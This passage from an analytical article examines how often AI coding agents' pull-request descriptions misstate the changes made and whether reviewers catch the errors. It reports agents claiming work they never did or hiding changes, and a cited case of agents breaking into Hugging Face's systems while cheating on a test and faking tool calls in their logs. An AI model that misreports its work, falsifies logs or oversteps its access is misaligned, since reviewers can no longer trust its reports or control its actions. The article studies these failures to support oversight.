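| False alarms | 42 | 78 |
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
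| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |

The test produced 42 false alarms across 409 reports, or about one for every ten reports, which a developer could tolerate. The more detailed instructions evidently help, although the comparison can't show whether the categories or some other part of the procedure made the difference.

The labels are the test's weak point because the same researchers developed the detector and decided which claims were unfaithful. They acknowledge that the detector and the labels may share errors. The test also counted only alarms about claims the researchers had already labelled.

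About one in five claims in this test was unfaithful. If only one in fifty were, and the detector otherwise performed the same, its precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) would fall to about 44%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the true one for pull-request descriptions.

The bigger obstacle is that public pull requests rarely include a session record. With only the diff, the detector would have to either flag every claim about testing as unsupported or let them all through. SWE-chat sessions that led to a pull request would work as input, and so would the Copilot session pages that Sohail and colleagues collected. The Copilot pages would be the better place to start, because it is clearer who wrote the pull request descriptions.

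Even a full log has gaps. The agent that filtered Biome's output discarded the relevant lines before they were logged. Agents can also falsify logs. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, into OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected someone to inspect their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear signs of faked tool calls. Nothing suggests that this is common in ordinary coding, but a log is more reliable evidence if the software around the agent writes it and the agent can't change it.

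## Do reviewers catch inaccurate descriptions?

Nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers notice that a description is wrong. As indirect evidence, Gong and colleagues found that developers merged 28.3% of the agent pull requests flagged for poorly matching descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the rest. But most of that gap comes from Copilot pull requests that may have been unfinished, and most agent pull requests from that period have no recorded review.

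### The gap in merge rates

These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. The flagged group's acceptance rate is 51.7 percentage points lower, not "51.7% lower" as Gong and colleagues describe it. In relative terms, it is 65% lower.

Copilot supplied 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests, and developers merged even its unflagged pull requests less often than most other agents'. To adjust for this, the last column of the table gives the number of flagged pull requests that developers would have merged if they had merged each agent's flagged pull requests at the same rate as its unflagged ones.

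| Agent | Merge rate, not flagged | Merge rate, flagged | Flagged and merged | Expected at the agent's usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 59.4% | 3.4% | 8 of 234 | 139 |
| OpenAI Codex | 87.2% | 62.5% | 80 of 128 | 112 |
| Cursor | 73.3% | 67.7% | 21 of 31 | 23 |
| Devin | 58.3% | 45.5% | 5 of 11 | 6 |
| Claude Code | 69.3% | 50.0% | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| All | 80.0% | 28.3% | 115 of 406 | 281 |

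If the flagged pull requests had merged at their agents' usual rates, about 69% would have merged. The mix of agents therefore explains only about 11 points of the 51.7-point gap in merge rates. The other 41 points amount to 166 fewer merges than expected, and Copilot accounts for 131 of those. Abandoned drafts could explain many of them. A developer who closes an empty pull request has noticed that the work is missing, but may never have read the description.

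Excluding Copilot's pull requests, developers merged 62% of the flagged pull requests and 82% of the others. The gap is still clear, but almost all of it comes from Codex. Developers merged 27 of the 44 flagged pull requests from Cursor, Devin and Claude Code, compared with about 30 expected at those agents' usual merge rates.

The 20-point gap could also be an underestimate, because about a quarter of the flags in the labelled sample were false alarms. If the same share applies here, and developers merged the wrongly flagged pull requests at the usual rate, they still merged about 55% of the inaccurately described pull requests from agents other than Copilot.

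A rejection also doesn't show that the reviewer objected to the description. A vague request might lead an agent to write both poor code and a poor description, and a reviewer could reject the code without noticing anything wrong with the description.

Gong and colleagues tried to rule out some other explanations with regression models that controlled for the amount of changed code, the number of changed files, the type of task and the agent. Flagged pull requests still had lower acceptance rates and longer merge times (p < 0.001 for both). The paper reports the size of these effects only in its supplement, and with 23,247 pull requests even a modest effect can produce a very small p-value.

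The controls also leave out the project, the quality of the code and whether the agent had finished. Controlling for the agent adjusts for Copilot's lower overall merge rate, but it can't separate Copilot's abandoned drafts from its finished pull requests. Repeating the regression without empty diffs would be more informative. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish causation.

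### Did flagged pull requests take longer to merge?

Developers took an average of 55.8 hours to merge the flagged pull requests they accepted, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. However, the paper's breakdown by agent gives much lower averages.

| Agent | Flagged merges in the breakdown | Mean hours, flagged | Mean hours, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77 | 38.6 | 5.7 |
| Cursor | 21 | 28.9 | 23.1 |
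| GitHub Copilot | 8 | 24.0 | 70.2 |
| Devin | 5 | 14.4 | 21.8 |
| Claude Code | 1 | 6.1 | 31.4 |
| All rows combined | 112 | 34.4 | 12.9 |
| Published overall figure | 115 | 55.8 | 16.0 |

The breakdown covers 112 of the 115 flagged merges. For the overall average to be right, the missing three must have taken about 856 hours (five weeks) each. The merge rates imply that all three were Codex's. Together they would account for 40% of the total time the 115 pull requests spent open.

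The other group's breakdown also omits some merges, 58 in all, which must have taken about 1,000 hours on average. So both breakdowns appear to exclude the slowest merges, perhaps with a cut-off of about a month. Excluding these merges from both groups shrinks the gap between them from 40 hours to about 21.

Even the smaller gap depends on Codex. Among the other four agents' merged pull requests, flagged ones took an average of 25 hours to merge and unflagged ones took 41. Only 35 were flagged, though, which is too few to show that flagged pull requests merge faster.

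Averages are also a poor summary of these times, because a few pull requests that stay open for days can dominate them. Watanabe and colleagues found that the median Codex pull request in the curated subset was open for 0.02 hours, or a little over a minute, before someone merged or closed it.

Gong and colleagues also report a comparison of ranks, which is less sensitive to extreme cases. Their effect size (Cliff's δ = 0.310) means that a randomly chosen flagged merge would be slower than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 65% of the time. So flagged pull requests probably did tend to merge more slowly, at least for Codex. One possible reason is that owners had usually already checked the pull requests that were merged within a minute, while those that waited for another person took longer regardless of their descriptions.

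### Why the gap isn't 40 wasted hours

Time to merge runs from when a pull request opens until someone merges it, including nights, weekends and days when nobody looks at it. A reviewer might spend ten minutes on a pull request that stays open for a week. Gong and colleagues' data therefore don't support their conclusions that a poorly matching description wastes "around 40 hours per PR" and that automatic checks could recover thousands of hours of review effort.

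The 40-hour figure also applies only to the 115 flagged pull requests that developers merged. The other 291 have no merge time, so multiplying 40 hours by 406 would be wrong even if all of the waiting time were spent working.

Flagged pull requests received fewer reviews and comments than the others, averaging 0.42 reviews and 0.37 comments compared with 0.74 and 0.64. Gong and colleagues rate both differences as negligible in size. These counts don't measure how long anyone spent reading, but nothing in them suggests that poor descriptions led to more discussion.

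They also limit how many errors reviewers can have pointed out in comments. The flagged pull requests averaged 0.37 comments each, so at least 62% had none. Developers merged only 115 of them, so at least roughly half of the 291 unmerged ones closed without a comment.

### How many agent pull requests does anyone review?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 20,621 (61.38%) of the 33,596 pull requests in the curated subset had no recorded reviews. Another 7,625 (22.7%) had reviews only from AI agents, and 5,350 (15.9%) had some human participation.

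A maintainer can read a diff and merge it without writing anything, so a pull request with no recorded review may still have been read. Duma and colleagues count even a formal approval without a comment as no review. They may also have missed some written reviews. Their total of 39,122 review comments exactly matches the number of entries that Watanabe and colleagues list for AIDev's table of general comments, but AIDev stores another 28,875 reviews and 26,868 comments on specific lines of code in separate tables. The true share of pull requests without any recorded review is therefore probably below 61%.

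Someone also read many of these pull requests without leaving a record of it. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) found that the same account submitted and merged 77.51% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.63% of human ones. Copilot and Devin use their own accounts. If they never merged their own work, the merge rates in the curated subset imply that about 97% of the other agents' merged pull requests were merged by the person using the agent.

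These developers knew what they had asked for, and with Codex they could inspect the changes before opening the pull request, so a false description may not have misled them. It could still mislead a colleague who later reads the project's history to find out why something changed.

Light review isn't specific to agents' pull requests either. Duma and colleagues compared pull requests by agents and people in the same repositories, and found visible human participation in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's. A reviewer who writes "@copilot update the README as well" may have caught a false claim, but Duma and colleagues would count that comment as an instruction.

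### Review has become more common

More recent data suggest that fewer agent pull requests are now merged unread. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers pull requests up to February 2026 from 2,860 repositories, each with at least ten stars and pull requests from both agents and people. The share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 12% in February 2026, slightly below the 14% for people's pull requests.

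The median time to merge agents' pull requests also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. Both changes came mostly after the period that Gong and colleagues studied, so reviewers may catch more errors now than they did then.

But much of this review involves only one person. Averaging across projects for the whole period, Agarwal and colleagues found that the pull request's author was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human ones. Another person took part in 25% of the agent pull requests and 48% of the human ones.

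Agarwal and colleagues point out that the developer who started the agent can count either as an independent reviewer or as an author reviewing their own work. When the agent wrote the description, it seems reasonable to treat the developer as an independent reviewer for catching errors in it, since the developer didn't write it. But the developer may also be inclined to trust the description, having just seen the agent report success.

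Projects also seem to choose which changes to review. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of refactoring changes and 25% of bug fixes were not reviewed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that developers skip changes they consider less risky. If developers judge risk from the title and description, an inaccurate description could keep a change from being reviewed at all. For example, they might merge a pull request titled "add parser tests" without review, even though it also raises an upload limit.

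### What reviewers write about

Few comments are detailed enough to show whether the reviewer compared the description with the code. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests (22%). Of the 9,403 comments, 2,735 remained after the researchers removed those that were not in English or that contained only links, emoji, thanks or short replies.

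*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) sorted 19,007 comments by subject. The largest group, 38.5%, concerned what the code does, followed by restructuring at 14% and documentation at 11.4%. The documentation group covers guides and changelogs, so it doesn't show how often reviewers questioned the pull request's description.

These were inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of the diff. They are a poor place to look for complaints about unimplemented claims, because a missing change has no line to comment on. A reviewer would more naturally ask "Where is the README update?" in the general conversation.

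Reviewers sometimes look beyond the diff. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 inline comments on agent pull requests opened between December 2024 and September 2026. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named something that already existed in the repository but wasn't part of the change. These comments could include complaints about a file the agent said it had updated, but also suggestions to reuse an existing function. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher.

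*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that reviewers wanted more than a good description before putting effort into an AI-written pull request. They looked for a limited scope, reasons connected to the project, evidence of checking beyond CI, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility afterwards. But 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, which leaves less time to check each description. The survey relied on self-reports, so it doesn't measure how many errors reviewers find.

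GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* warns that clean code and passing tests can make approval too easy. As support, it cites research in which reviewers felt better about approving agents' code. According to Farrag, that study covered one Python repository and measured the emotion in reviewers' reactions, so it is weak evidence of how carefully reviewers check.

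A more direct answer would not be hard to get. Gong and colleagues have already identified 432 faulty descriptions, and the discussions on those pull requests are public. A researcher could read them and count how often someone pointed out the error, or how often the author corrected the description before the merge. This would miss reviewers who noticed an error and said nothing. An experiment could include them by giving reviewers pull requests with errors planted in the descriptions and asking them afterwards what the change contained.

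### Three quick checks

Gong and colleagues recommend three checks that reviewers can make without reading the diff in detail. The paper gives no figures for how well they work, but what each can reveal is fairly clear.

| Check | What it finds | What it misses | Possible false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diff empty? | Work that the agent never did or never committed | A false claim in a pull request that contains any other change | A draft that the agent has only just opened |
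| Is the text too short for the amount of changed code? | Some omissions in large changes | A small but important omission, and any false claim in a long description | A library update that rewrites a long lockfile |
| Does the text contain template markers, such as "[WIP]" or "I'm starting to work on it"? | Placeholder text and unfinished work | Any specific claim that is false | Finished work with an old title |

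The first check is the most reliable and takes a few seconds. It would probably have caught many of Copilot's unimplemented claims in Gong and colleagues' data, though an empty diff is hard to overlook even without it.

The second check is less effective for agents that write long descriptions, because three paragraphs can omit a changed setting as easily as one sentence can. Watanabe and colleagues found that Claude Code and Copilot produced long descriptions. The third check targets placeholder text, most of which a reader would probably notice without being told to look.

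The invented pull request from the first section passes all three, despite its false README claim and the unmentioned change to the upload limit. Its diff isn't empty, five sentences are enough for such a small change, and the text contains no template markers.

Comparing the description with the list of changed files would expose the false claim, because the README isn't on the list. It would also give a strong hint of the omission, because the list includes `settings.py`, which the description doesn't mention. GitHub shows this list with every pull request, so the comparison usually takes a minute or less, though it is easy to overlook a file when hundreds have changed. The comparison can't show whether "All tests pass" is true, or reveal an unmentioned edit inside a file that the description does mention.
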